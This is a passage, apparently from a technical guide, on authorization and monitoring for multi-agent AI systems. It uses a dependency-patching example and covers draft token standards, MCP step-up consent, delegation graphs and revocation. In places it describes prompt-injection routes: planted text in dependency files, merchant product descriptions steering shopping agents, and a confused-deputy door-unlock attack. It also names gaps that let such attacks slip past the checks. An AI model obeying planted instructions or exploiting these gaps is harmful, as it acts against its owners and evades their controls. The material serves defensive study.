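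The patching system needs a mixture of approaches. Its routine steps suit a registered workflow, with structured details for the repository, file and package, and a gateway that looks up the fixed version. A mistaken merge would do the most harm, so the record for that step should name the pull request that the patcher opened during the same run. If a contributor then tricked the classifier into labelling another pull request as the fix for a critical flaw, the merge would be refused, as long as the classifier's output could not change the record.

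## Bind the token to the intent and check it again at each step

A record of the task has no effect until a server checks the agent's calls against it. To allow that check, the token has to identify both the record and the agent entitled to act on it. Goswami's Agentic JWT is a detailed attempt to put both in an OAuth token, but the June 2026 draft still doesn't require a check that would stop the classifier from getting `repo:write`.

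### How Agentic JWT identifies an agent

Agentic JWT identifies each agent, and not just the application, by a checksum of the agent's setup. The setup consists of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the agent's tools, and settings such as the model's name and temperature. A library called the shim, which runs inside the application, arranges these in a standard order and computes

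checksum = SHA-256(prompt, tools, configuration).

The result is a string of 64 characters that changes completely if anyone changes a word of the prompt. Registration and checking work like this:

1. Before the agent runs, the application sends its setup to the authorization server, normally with a public key for that agent.
2. The server computes the checksum itself and stores it. If another agent already has the same checksum, the server rejects the registration.
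3. When the agent needs a token, the shim computes the checksum again from the running agent's setup and sends it with the request.
4. The server refuses the request if this checksum differs from the latest one it has stored.

This should catch an attacker who rewrites the classifier's instructions or gives it a new tool for writing to GitHub. By default, though, for each tool the checksum covers only the name, parameters and description, so someone could change the code behind a tool without changing the checksum. Developers can include the code of sensitive tools, but they then have to register the agent again whenever its logic changes.

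The prompt has a similar gap. Most prompts are templates with blanks that the application fills in at run time, for example with a user's request or a tool's output. The checksum covers only the template, so it stays the same when the classifier reads a `pom.xml` file with a planted instruction in it. Goswami (2025) admits that legitimate substitutions are difficult to distinguish from prompt injection, and proposes a list of permitted substitutions, but acknowledges that this still needs testing across a range of real situations.

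### What the token contains

Under the June 2026 draft, the patcher's token might look like this (the values are invented, and some standard fields are missing):

```
{
  "sub": "patcher",
  "aud": "https://api.github.com",
  "exp": 1767225900,
  "scope": "repo:write",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the patcher's public key" },
  "intent": {
    "workflow_id": "dependency-patch-v3",
    "workflow_step": "step_4_set_version",
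    "executed_by": "patcher",
    "delegation_chain": "5d02c91be7704fa8",
    "step_sequence_hash": "e19a3370bb25d6c4"
  },
  "agent_proof": {
    "agent_checksum": "sha256:71fe...",
    "registration_id": "reg_patcher_1767220000"
  }
}
```

The workflow fields refer to a list of steps that an administrator registered in advance. The server produces `delegation_chain` by joining the agents' names, as in `supervisor|planner|patcher`, hashing the result with SHA-256 and keeping the first 16 characters. It does the same with the names of the completed steps. GitHub could compare these values with the ones it expects, but it couldn't read the names from them.

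The token in the 2025 paper contained more information about the task. Its delegation chain was a readable list, and a field named `execution_context` gave the repository, branch and commit. The 2026 draft has no such field, so if two pushes to different repositories start the same workflow, the patcher's two tokens could have identical intent fields. The draft also puts the agent's name in `sub` and has no field for the user. The token therefore records which step of a registered procedure the agent is carrying out, but not what someone asked for.

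### The checks at issuance and at the API

Goswami requires the authorization server to make these checks in order:

1. The request uses the `agent_checksum` grant, the new method for obtaining these tokens.
2. The agent's ID is in the registry.
3. The submitted checksum matches the registered one.
4. If workflow checking is on, the agent may carry out the named step, the earlier required steps are complete, and any required approval has taken place.
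5. If all of these pass, the server creates and signs the token.

The resource server then verifies the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. It confirms that the token contains a checksum and a registration ID, and may compare the checksum with those of known agents. If a workflow applies, it checks that the step is allowed to use this API. It also checks the scopes. Finally, it can require the agent to sign the call with its own key, which would enforce the token's sender constraint.

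The draft recommends, but does not require, that resource servers make that last check, which verifies that the caller holds the private key. It also describes creating the key pair as optional at registration, even though the token must contain a public key. If GitHub skips the check, any agent that obtains the patcher's token can use it.

### The classifier asks for `repo:write`

Suppose the classifier has a general tool for making web requests. Planted text leads the classifier to call GitHub, and the shim requests `repo:write` from the authorization server. The outcome depends on what else that request contains.

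| Request | Result under the mandatory checks |
|---|---|
| Workflow checking is off | Checks 1 to 3 pass, check 4 doesn't run, and the server can issue the token |
| Workflow checking is on, and the classifier names its own step | Check 4 passes, because the step has no list of allowed scopes |
| Workflow checking is on, and the classifier names the patching step | Check 4 refuses if the step is reserved for the patcher |
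| The classifier gives the patcher's ID and checksum | The checks can pass, but the token contains the patcher's key |

The first row is the default. A client turns on workflow checking by including a field in its request, and the server treats a missing field as off. An administrator who wants the protection has to make the server reject requests that lack the field. In the 2025 paper, Goswami writes that switching off workflow tracking saves effort but leaves some threats unaddressed.

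The third row also depends on configuration, because naming the agent allowed to perform a step is optional. In the fourth row, the shim is supposed to prevent the impersonation. The checksum is not secret, because every token issued to the patcher contains it in readable form. The remaining protection is therefore the optional signature check at GitHub.

The draft doesn't require a check of the requested scopes against those the agent is allowed. The server may grant fewer scopes than the client requested, but it doesn't have to. The draft lists "scope inflation" among its threats and "scope binding" among its remedies, and it recommends suitable scope restrictions at each step. But neither the agent's record nor the step's record has a field for storing those restrictions. Ordinary OAuth limits wouldn't help, because they apply to the application as a whole.

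The repair is simple. An administrator can add a list of allowed scopes to both records and have the server calculate

S(issued) = S(requested) ∩ S(agent) ∩ S(step)

before it creates the token. For the classifier, {`repo:write`} ∩ {`vuln:read`} is empty whatever step it names, so the server should refuse. This is the check that ought to stop the request. If it fails, the resource server has a second chance, provided someone has given it a table of which steps may call which API.

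### Who reports that a step is complete

Even with workflow checking on, the server relies on the client for the history of the job. Suppose the owner must approve a patch at step 3 before the patcher can change a file at step 4. The patcher's request includes a list like this:

```
"completed_steps": ["step_1_read", "step_2_lookup", "step_3_approval"]
```

The server confirms that `step_3_approval` is on the list, but the procedure doesn't require it to check that the owner gave the approval. A faulty or compromised shim could add the step, and the hash in the token would then preserve the false history. Goswami elsewhere describes the authorization server as keeping track of the workflow's state, but in the defined procedure the server reads that state from the request. A safer server would record the approval when the owner gives it and ignore the client's version.

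The delegation chain is weak for a similar reason. The client supplies it, and the draft only recommends that the server check whether each agent is registered and whether each parent authorized the hand-off. A later passage requires checking the chain against the workflow when workflow checking is on, but the workflow's definition has no place to specify who may delegate to whom. In one example, the chain ends with the requesting agent, which fits the recommended check, but in another it contains only that agent's parents. Two companies that followed different examples would reject each other's chains.

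A later revision could fix these mistakes, and an implementer can fix them sooner. But a product that "supports Agentic JWT" may do little more than confirm that an agent's prompt template hasn't changed, so a buyer should ask to see the server refuse the classifier's request.

### The evidence for Agentic JWT

Goswami ran the patching system twice, once with ordinary client-credentials tokens and once with intent tokens, and reproduced twelve kinds of attack in each run. A proxy stood in for GitHub and osv.dev, which don't support the new tokens. The 2025 paper reports that the prototype blocked every threat request with less than 2 milliseconds of overhead. It doesn't give the number of requests or the results for each attack, and defers the full results to a journal article.

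That article does not seem to have appeared. The June 2026 draft refers readers to a companion paper for the experiments. The one performance figure it adds is that issuing a token takes about 4.3% longer than in standard OAuth. The reported success is hard to reconcile with the draft's checks, since scope inflation was one of the twelve attacks. The prototype may include checks that the draft omits, or the tests may have been run with workflow checking on and a specific agent assigned to each step. Until the details are public, the result is better treated as a demonstration that the design can work than as evidence of how often it fails.

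### Transaction tokens

Another group of proposals starts from the chain of services that handles a request. As a request passes from one service to the next inside a company's systems, the identity of the user or program behind it may be lost. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries the user's identity, the program's identity and the authorization context through the whole chain. The proposal also covers jobs that begin inside the company, which suits a system that starts working when someone pushes code.

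The transaction token gives each service a reliable record of the original request, but the service still has to check whether the latest call fits that request. The design also assumes a single trust domain. The company's own gateway could read the token before calling GitHub, but GitHub would be outside the domain.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the idea to hand-offs between agents. Whenever a new agent takes over, a central service replaces the token, updating the information about the agents but keeping the user and the original actor unchanged. The patcher therefore can't change the record of who started the job, and the central service can check at each replacement whether the patcher should be involved.

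### SPT-Txn's narrowing chain and receipts

Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, goes further and ties each token to one exact call. The design has a chain of three kinds of token:

- The Compliance Attestation Token sets the most that anyone in the chain may do and how many times they may delegate.
- A Capability Token passes on some of that authority. There can be several in a row.
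- The Transaction Token authorizes one call and expires within seconds.

Each Capability Token contains a hash of its parent token, so an agent can't attach its token to a more permissive parent. A token can't outlast its parent or exceed its parent's scope. Omitting a restriction from a token doesn't remove it, because the gateway intersects the restrictions from the whole chain. For example, if a parent limits the patcher to one merge, that limit still applies when the next token contains no restriction on merges.

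Before the call, the agent declares what it will do:

```
{
  "tool": "merge_pull_request",
  "params": { "repository": "Y", "number": 14 },
  "target": "https://git.example/api"
}
```

The issuer puts a hash of this declaration in the Transaction Token. When the patcher makes the call, the gateway recomputes the hash from the actual tool, arguments and destination. If the patcher tries to merge pull request 41, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses the call. The match has to be exact, which avoids the problem with similarity vectors.

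Exact matching requires the issuer and the gateway to write the declaration identically. If they interpret a repeated field differently, an attacker might get approval for one action and carry out another. Coetzee ranks this as the most likely serious failure. The draft therefore requires both sides to use the same software for this step and to reject anything ambiguous, including duplicate fields and decimal numbers.

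SPT-Txn also includes the comparison that Agentic JWT lacks. The issuer grants only the requested scopes that policy permits for that program, and the gateway checks the chain's limits again when the call arrives. A classifier whose policy allowed only `vuln:read` could not obtain `repo:write` by requesting it.

A gateway that keeps evidence must also sign a receipt for every decision, including refusals. The receipt contains hashes of the token, the policy and the declared action, but not the data itself. It distinguishes violations from outages, so an investigator can tell an attempted attack from an unreachable server. The receipts go into a log that an outside witness countersigns, which makes it difficult for the operator to rewrite it later.

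Coetzee describes the hash as a direct defense against an attacker who redirects an agent mid-task, but this is true only of tokens the agent already holds. If, before the patcher requests a token, planted text persuades it to merge pull request 41, the patcher will declare 41 and the hash will bind the token to the attacker's choice. The issuer therefore has to compare the declaration with a record that the agent didn't write. Coetzee leaves a separate policy layer to judge whether the declared action is wise, and acknowledges that the system can't stop an agent from doing harm it has permission to do.

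### How far each draft has progressed

| Draft | Standing |
|---|---|
| Transaction Tokens | OAuth working group draft, revised July 30, 2026. The group has reached consensus and plans to submit it for IETF approval in December 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents | One person's informational draft, May 2026, due to expire November 23, 2026 |
| Agentic JWT | One person's informational draft, June 2026, due to expire December 29, 2026 |
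| SPT-Txn | One person's experimental draft, July 2026, due to expire January 20, 2027 |

None of these is a standard yet, and only Transaction Tokens has the backing of a working group. IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reports an implementation of an earlier version of that draft, with a live public demonstration. Anyone can post an individual draft, and it lapses after six months unless its writer renews it. Coetzee's latest revision corrects two substantive errors, including a reference to the wrong standard. Anyone adopting Agentic JWT also has a patent interest to consider, which Goswami (2026) disclosed to the IETF in *Abhishek Goswami's Statement about IPR related to draft-goswami-agentic-jwt*.

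A company that wants to start now could narrow the scopes with token exchange and keep the task record at its own gateway. It could switch to transaction tokens later to carry the record between internal services.

### When to check the intent again

A token that fits a task may no longer fit it an hour later. Checking every call against the record is best where software can do it with little overhead. Some events call for a fuller review of whether the record itself still applies.

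| What changed | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The supervisor hands work to the patcher | Whether this step belongs to the patcher, and which scopes it needs |
| The scope | The patcher asks for `pr:merge` | Whether the task calls for a merge |
| The task | The fix also requires changes to the login code | Whether the owner has approved the larger job |
| The resource | A test server comes with its own credential | What the credential allows |
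| The time | The job resumes after a night's pause | Whether the task is still open and the approval still stands |

A hand-off is the easiest of these to detect because the new agent needs a token anyway. Raut's design replaces the token at every hand-off, which makes each one a natural checkpoint.

A changed task is harder to handle because the agent may be the only party that notices the change. The patcher may have a good reason to edit more files, such as a renamed function, but it shouldn't be able to widen the record by explaining why. The server should stop the job and get a new record from the owner, or from a policy the owner approved in advance. Otherwise an attacker could widen the task by planting an explanation.

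New resources are easy to miss because the call that obtains them may be proper. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to spend $20 on one read-only computer in the cloud. The price, payment and delivery are correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential. Checking the purchase can't reveal the extra access, because an identical purchase could have produced a harmless credential. A refund wouldn't remove that access if the credential kept working.

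Zhu and Wang propose quarantining anything an agent acquires. A broker queries the provider about what the new resource can do, compares the answer with the task's limits, and only then lets the agent use it, without handing over the raw credential. In tests, the system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang wrote these sequences in advance, and the result assumes that every acquisition and later use goes through the broker. The principle is useful even without their software. Permission to create a machine shouldn't automatically include permission to use whatever identity comes with it, and Amazon's cloud service already separates the two.

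The passage of time is one trigger for checking the intent again, but renewing a short-lived token doesn't necessarily include that check. An intent token normally lasts five minutes, so an agent working for eight hours would need 96 of them. With workflow checking off, the server would confirm 96 times that the agent's setup was unchanged but never check whether the owner had canceled the job. Each renewal should therefore include a check of the task's status. Coetzee also lets an issuer require more recent proof of a program's identity for certain actions, so the requirement could be stricter for a merge than for a read.

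### Step-up consent in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol specification of July 28, 2026 covers one of these triggers, a new scope, with its step-up procedure. The server's refusal looks like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="pr:merge"
```

The client must treat the scopes in the refusal as authoritative for that operation, so it isn't expected to check whether the task requires a merge. The specification doesn't define how the authorization server works, and the step-up procedure doesn't require the consent screen to show the task or the agent requesting the permission. A user might see only that an application they already trust is requesting permission to merge pull requests.

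Authorization is also optional in MCP, and the procedure applies to connections over the web. Tools that run on the user's computer usually get their credentials from that computer's environment, so a local coding agent may never trigger a step-up request.

The procedure doesn't account for elapsed time either. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The token passes every check because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, when connecting the server. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm this particular deletion.

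*Txn Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes letting a server challenge a single operation. The client would take the challenge to an authorization server, which would get approval from the user or the organization and issue a transaction token as evidence. That token could cover a single merge, whereas a step-up leaves the session with the merge scope. The proposal is a June 2026 draft, due to expire on December 27.

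#### Consent fatigue

Users are more likely to give the reflexive approvals South warns about if every check prompts them. MCP's specification warns that badly configured scopes may require frequent user interaction. It advises servers to request everything an operation needs at once, and clients to give up after a few failed attempts. Kapoor, in *Fixing `insufficient_scope` 403s in MCP Step-Up Authorization*, notes that faulty clients can also trigger repeated consent prompts through a scope-swapping loop like the one WunderGraph found.

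Some clients have had the opposite problem. In a February 2026 bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the coding tool Cursor found no way to approve a new scope during a session and had to log out completely and go through consent again. One report doesn't show how common this is, but the inconvenience gives developers a reason to request every scope at the start.

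The solution is to have software handle most of the approvals. Suppose the company receives 40 pushes a day, and each job has five steps. Asking the owner to approve every step would produce 200 requests a day, and asking only about merges would produce 40. If the gateway can confirm that the patcher opened the pull request during the same run and changed only the recorded package, the owner needs to see only the exceptions. Each request should show what differs from the record, since a list of scope names wouldn't help the owner decide.

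### Why a valid signature may cover a poor decision

All these checks compare a call with a record, so they can miss a bad choice that fits the record. Research on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents, gives the clearest measurements of this problem.

AP2 uses signed statements called mandates to prove that a user authorized a purchase. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, describe three of them, covering what the user wants, what is in the cart and how to pay. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the checkout and payment mandates share a digest of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can apply the payment to a different purchase. The signatures prove who approved the transaction and that nobody altered it afterward, but as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out, they don't constrain how the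 agent made its decision.

Merchants write the product descriptions that shopping agents read before choosing what to buy. Louck and colleagues tested whether these descriptions could mislead agents running the small Gemini models that AP2's sample software uses by default. They also built a defense that compares each purchase with the user's request and with what the merchant displayed.

| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | What the defense does |
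|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another user's payment details | 90% | Blocks the lookup |
| The cart differs from what the user saw | 56% | Blocks the purchase |
| The agent picks a more expensive item | 73.3% | Asks the user about the extra spending |

The first two attacks leave a discrepancy that software can find, and in the tests the defense blocked them without stopping any legitimate purchase. In the third, the text contains only a factual claim about the products, such as whether one is in stock, and no instruction. Based on that claim, the agent chooses a more expensive item that the merchant does offer at that price. Every signature is valid and the cart matches the listing, so the defense has no inconsistency to block. A budget stated in advance helps, because the defense can then determine, without asking, whether the spending is authorized.

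This attack worked on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of two models from other companies, so training can probably reduce the problem. But Louck and colleagues found that neither price nor general capability predicted which models would resist.

AP2's designers expected agents to be misled. They rely on constraints in the mandates, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted sellers, to limit the damage. Yet the sample agent for purchases with a user present creates its mandates without constraints, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations. Agentic JWT's default setting likewise leaves its workflow checking unused.

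In the patching system, a contributor might write in a file that the lowest fixed version of a library has a serious bug. The patcher then picks a later version, which the vulnerability database also lists as fixed. The gateway can refuse the call if the owner's record specifies the lowest fixed version, but if the record allows any fixed version, the call passes no matter how often the gateway checks it. For choices like that, an approval request should show the owner the other available versions. The gateway should take that list from the database, because the patcher's explanation may only repeat the contributor's claim.

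## Monitor permissions gained through chains of delegation

A gateway that checks one call at a time can approve every step of a job even when a low-privilege agent is steering a high-privilege one. The owner of the patching system therefore needs to know what each agent can do with its own tokens and what it can get other agents to do. OAuth's records cover only the first. Ibrahim and Li point out that scopes capture approval for fixed actions, while agents that delegate to one another also need a way to represent transitive permissions.

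### What to log

The orchestrator should write a record whenever one agent gives work to another, and the authorization server should write one whenever it issues or refuses a token. The record for the classifier's token might look like this (the values are invented):

```
event:      token issued          time:     10:02:14
user:       patching-owner        task:     push-1002
parent:     supervisor            child:    classifier
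held:       vuln:read repo:read repo:write pr:create pr:merge
requested:  vuln:read
granted:    vuln:read
reason:     "identify the package ecosystem"
expires:    10:06:00              role list: version 12
token:      c-117                 parent token: s-040
```

The `held` field lists the parent's scopes, so software can compare them with those the child requested and received. The `task` field links the token to the orchestrator's record of when the job began and ended. Refusals belong in the log because repeated requests for `pr:merge` from the classifier may be the earliest sign of planted text. The reason may help an investigator, but an agent usually writes it, so no alert should depend on its being true.

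The orchestrator also needs to log the sender, recipient and task of each message between agents. Most other events can stay out of the delegation log. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) recorded 10,500 events from LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, and kept 2,000 of them as delegations. An event counted as a delegation only if it showed who called whom and for which permission, and which organization ran each agent.

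An intruder may try to edit the log afterward. Muruaga has each entry include a hash of the previous one, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. To detect that, the company has to publish the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach.

#### When agents share an identity

When agents share a client registration, the application itself has to fill in the `child` field, and a compromised classifier that can run the application's logging code can enter "patcher" there. More detailed logging doesn't help, because the same application supplies the extra details.

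The monitor should treat such agents as a single agent that holds every scope any of them can request. In the patching system, that means all five scopes, because the log contains no evidence to justify assuming fewer.

Separate identities and a token that lists the delegation path fix much of this. Even then, an investigator can see that the patcher merged a pull request just after the classifier replied, but can't tell whether the reply caused the merge.

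### Calculate what each agent can reach

The monitor can use these records to build a graph that links each agent to the live tokens it can use, and each token to the resources its scopes allow it to access. The graph also links one agent to another if the second may act on text from the first. The text can arrive in a message or through a shared resource, such as a file that one agent writes and another reads.

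For each agent, a short search then finds every other agent it can influence, directly or through others:

```
for each agent a:
    seen  = {a}
    queue = [a]
    while queue is not empty:
        b = take one agent from queue
        for each agent c that b can influence:
            if c is not in seen:
                add c to seen and to queue
    reach[a]    = all scopes held by agents in seen
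    indirect[a] = reach[a] minus held[a]
```

The classifier holds only `vuln:read`. If the supervisor reads the classifier's reply as free text and uses it to decide what to do next, the search adds the supervisor, which holds all five scopes. The classifier then reaches five scopes, four of them indirectly. It would also reach all five if it could instruct the planner and patcher directly. The patcher alone would be enough, since its four scopes and the classifier's one make up the full set. Adding only the planner would bring the total to two.

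The graph should also include the outside contributor, who holds no scopes but can write text that the agents read. The last column below shows the effect of limiting the classifier's reply to a fixed list of ecosystem names, such as "Maven" or "npm".

| Party | Scopes held | Reach with free-text replies | Reach with the classifier's reply limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 5 |
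| Classifier | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Patcher | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside contributor | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The change cuts the workers' indirect permissions from eight to four. It does not restrict the contributor, because the planner also reads dependency files and returns a plan in free text. An owner who checked only the classifier would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

Restricting a source to a fixed list of replies helps only if none of them can authorize anything. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. Even that one-word answer can determine whether confidential data leaves the company.

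Reach is an upper limit, because the patcher may refuse a strange request or a gateway may block the call. It is most useful for comparing the system with itself over time. *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, 2026) describes a fictional audit agent that starts with permission to read financial data, read cloud costs and write a summary. Over three months, developers add access to pay data, a tax filing service and outgoing email. Each addition has a sensible reason, but the agent can now email pay records to anyone. Recalculating reach whenever someone changes a role list would show the increase on the day it happened.

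### Four alerts

| Alert | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess grant | The child receives a scope that its parent doesn't hold or its role doesn't include | The classifier receives `repo:read` |
| No matching task | No open task calls for the scope | `pr:merge` appears during a job that only looks for flaws |
| Late use | A call arrives after its task has ended | The patcher changes a file for a canceled job |
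| Prohibited combination | Actions that are each permitted add up to one that isn't | The planner reads a password and the patcher posts a public comment |

The excess-grant alert applies the intersection rule to the log. It should never fire if the authorization server enforces that rule, so even one alert means the server is misconfigured or someone has found a way around the rule. The alert for a missing task depends on how specific the record of intent is. If the record permits merging in general, merging the wrong pull request won't trigger the alert.

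#### Work that continues after its task ends

An alert on late token use misses some late actions. Suppose the patcher asks GitHub at 10:04 to merge a pull request once its tests pass. The owner cancels the job at 10:05 and revokes the patcher's token. The tests pass at 10:20, and GitHub merges the code. The alert does not fire because no one has presented a token since 10:04.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list other things that can outlive a canceled task, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials that an agent obtained with the original token. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through in the two runs that only canceled the task and in a run that only retired the task's authority. In the two runs that also put a block at the service responsible for carrying out the action, the service rejected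 it.

The monitor should keep a list of the work that other services have accepted for each task. When the task ends, it checks with each service whether that work has finished, stopped or moved to another valid authorization. Zhu and Wang require a separate result for cases where the evidence is missing, because a timeout doesn't prove that the work stopped. The monitor should report the status as "unknown" for services that offer no way to check or block pending work.

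### Permitted actions that combine into a prohibited one

The planner's job may include reading a password file, and the patcher's may include posting a public comment. If both actions occur in the same task, they could leak the password. Muruaga handles this with a list of prohibited combinations and a history of actions. The gateway keeps one history for the whole session, so splitting the two actions between agents doesn't avoid the check.

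For the patching system, the list might contain:

```
pair:      read_secret + comment_public
sequence:  read_secret → write_file → open_pull_request
```

When the patcher tries to comment, the gateway finds `read_secret` in the history and refuses. The order doesn't matter for a pair, so reading the password after commenting would fail too. A sequence covers a longer route, in which an agent copies the password into a file and then opens a pull request that outsiders can read, even if other actions come in between.

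Muruaga proves that no permitted series of actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that:

- Every prohibited outcome needs at least one pair of actions that is on the list.
- The gateway checks actions one at a time. If it checked the read and the comment simultaneously, neither would be in the history yet and both would pass.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

The proof is short, because the gateway always refuses whichever action would complete a pair. Nearly all the difficulty is in listing the forbidden combinations. Muruaga's procedure is to sort the tools into classes of action, name the outcomes to prevent, find the shortest combination that produces each outcome, and confirm that the list covers them all. The tested domains needed three to nine pairs and at most eight sequences. Outcomes nobody thought of don't lower the coverage score.

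Muruaga tested the gateway with InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents that use tools. The test assumed that the model obeyed every attack and measured whether the gateway stopped the resulting call. With the complete list, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The check is much weaker against attacks that need only one harmful action, and 60.4% of those succeeded even with the complete list.

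Wrong labels have the same effect as missing pairs. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two data-export tools were mislabeled as ordinary writing. An attacker can also read the data in one session and send it in the next, because the history resets each session. The patching system would be vulnerable to this if every code push started a new session and the agents kept notes between sessions.

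### SEAgent follows the path between actions

Muruaga's check records that two actions occurred, but not whether anything passed from one to the other. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which tracks the path between actions. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent regardless of the permissions it holds.

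SEAgent builds a graph while the agents work. It adds a link when an agent calls a tool, receives a result, reads from a database or sends another agent a message. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. It also has labels for whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases also have labels for trustworthiness.

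Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with the rules. The rules in the tests blocked these paths:

- From unfiltered outside content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.
- From highly sensitive personal data to a tool that sends email.
- From an unverified database to any tool above low sensitivity.
- From an unverified agent to any tool above low sensitivity, including through other agents.

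The last rule deals with the confused deputy. In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs a web search agent that contains a hidden instruction to get the front door unlocked. The search agent can't unlock doors, so it asks the smart-lock agent, which can. SEAgent finds an unverified agent at the start of the path and refuses the call, even though the smart-lock agent has permission. A rule can instead have SEAgent ask the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

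#### How well it worked

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defense that keeps tools apart. They used InjecAgent and AgentDojo to measure attacks, and API-Bank, a benchmark of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools, to measure false positives.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
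| False positives, one tool | – | 5.26% | 0% |
| False positives, two tools | – | 18.31% | 0% |
| False positives, three or more tools | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in the InjecAgent benchmark, including a version in which the researchers planted instructions in a database. Those attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of harm.

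The results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected before the tests. The evidence on multi-agent systems is also much more limited than the table suggests. The researchers demonstrated the confused-deputy defense on a single case because they lacked a large benchmark. They tested whether teams of agents could still finish their work, but with the labels and rules turned off. No one has yet measured how often these rules would block legitimate work between agents.

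SEAgent's rules might block nearly every patch in the patching system. Dependency files are outside content, and a patch is a sensitive write that depends on them, so the first rule would block good and bad patches alike. The owner could have SEAgent ask for approval before each merge or could mark dependency files as trusted, but marking them as trusted would let planted text through. Ji and colleagues face the same dilemma with Wikipedia, which was involved in both of SEAgent's false positives. They suggest marking it as trusted, although anyone can edit it.

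### Resources that an agent acquires

An agent's permissions can grow during a job without a new grant from the authorization server, as they did when the cloud computer came with an administrator's credential. The monitor should add anything an agent acquires to the graph and recalculate permissions before the agent can use it. If the patcher starts a test server whose credential can deploy to production, the result will include permission to deploy, even though no role list contains it.

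Limits have to apply to the group of agents as well as to each agent. In Zhu and Wang's example, a task is allowed only one active helper, but the agent signs up for four under different names. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this, because the helpers are free. Zhu and Wang count resources by whoever ultimately controls them, so a new name or a new grant doesn't reset the count. Their limits can also cover combinations. For example, an agent may hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both.

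They connected the design to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and tested 18 cases. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container. Setting this up for real services may take considerable work. They audited five outside sources and found no single unit that supplied all the information the decision requires.

Permissions to act can add up in the same way. Zhou and Zhang describe a task to buy one item, in which two purchasing agents may each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. Retrying after a timeout can have the same result if the first purchase went through. To prevent this, they have each agent reserve part of a shared allowance before it acts, and they give every retry the same identifier as the original attempt. Two patchers that may each merge once would need the same arrangement.

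### Revoke one path and keep the others

Suppose a nightly audit job also uses the classifier, and the owner discovers that someone has tampered with the supervisor. Revoking everything below the supervisor would disable the classifier and interrupt the audit. If the owner leaves the classifier alone, it may keep working for the compromised supervisor.

VERA withdraws a single link between two agents. It works out which agents had authority before the change and have none afterward:

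*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

Here *G* is the delegation graph, *e* is the withdrawn link, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a valid path connects to a trusted starting point. The symbol \ means "except". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it uses *e*. The audit job still has a path to the classifier, so the classifier stays active.

This takes two searches of the graph, and the software ran them in about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signed evidence for the result took about 464 milliseconds, but a server does that when it receives a revocation, not on every call.

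Owners are most likely to revoke several links at once during an incident. The program must remove all of those links before checking which agents are still supported. If the owner withdraws both the supervisor's link and the audit job's link, a program that considers each separately will find that the other still supports the classifier, and revoke nothing. In randomly generated graphs, handling the links separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches.

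Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input, running each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. They picked 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another parent. In all 320, VERA kept that agent active, while revoking everything below the link disabled it. This outcome follows from the definition, so it confirms that the software works but is weak evidence of how common the problem is. In 880 other withdrawals, the authority crossed from one organization to another, and a revocation confined to the first organization missed agents every time.

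VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough. If company policy requires both the supervisor and the audit job to approve the classifier's work, losing either approval should stop that work. VERA also doesn't specify how quickly a revocation spreads. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for *v* × (TTL + δ) further operations, which adds the delay, δ, to Parakhin's formula for expiring tokens. At 3,000 calls an hour, a five-minute token and a one-minute delay would allow 300 more calls.

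The classifier can stay active, but it should immediately lose the supervisor's token and any jobs it queued under that token, and work only with the audit job's token. Zhu and Wang warn that a shared worker could otherwise keep using the withdrawn authority while appearing to act under the valid one.

### How many alerts to expect

A detector can look accurate and still bury its users in false alarms. Take a company with 10,000 hand-offs a day, of which 5 are bad. A detector that flags 99% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones produces, on an average day:

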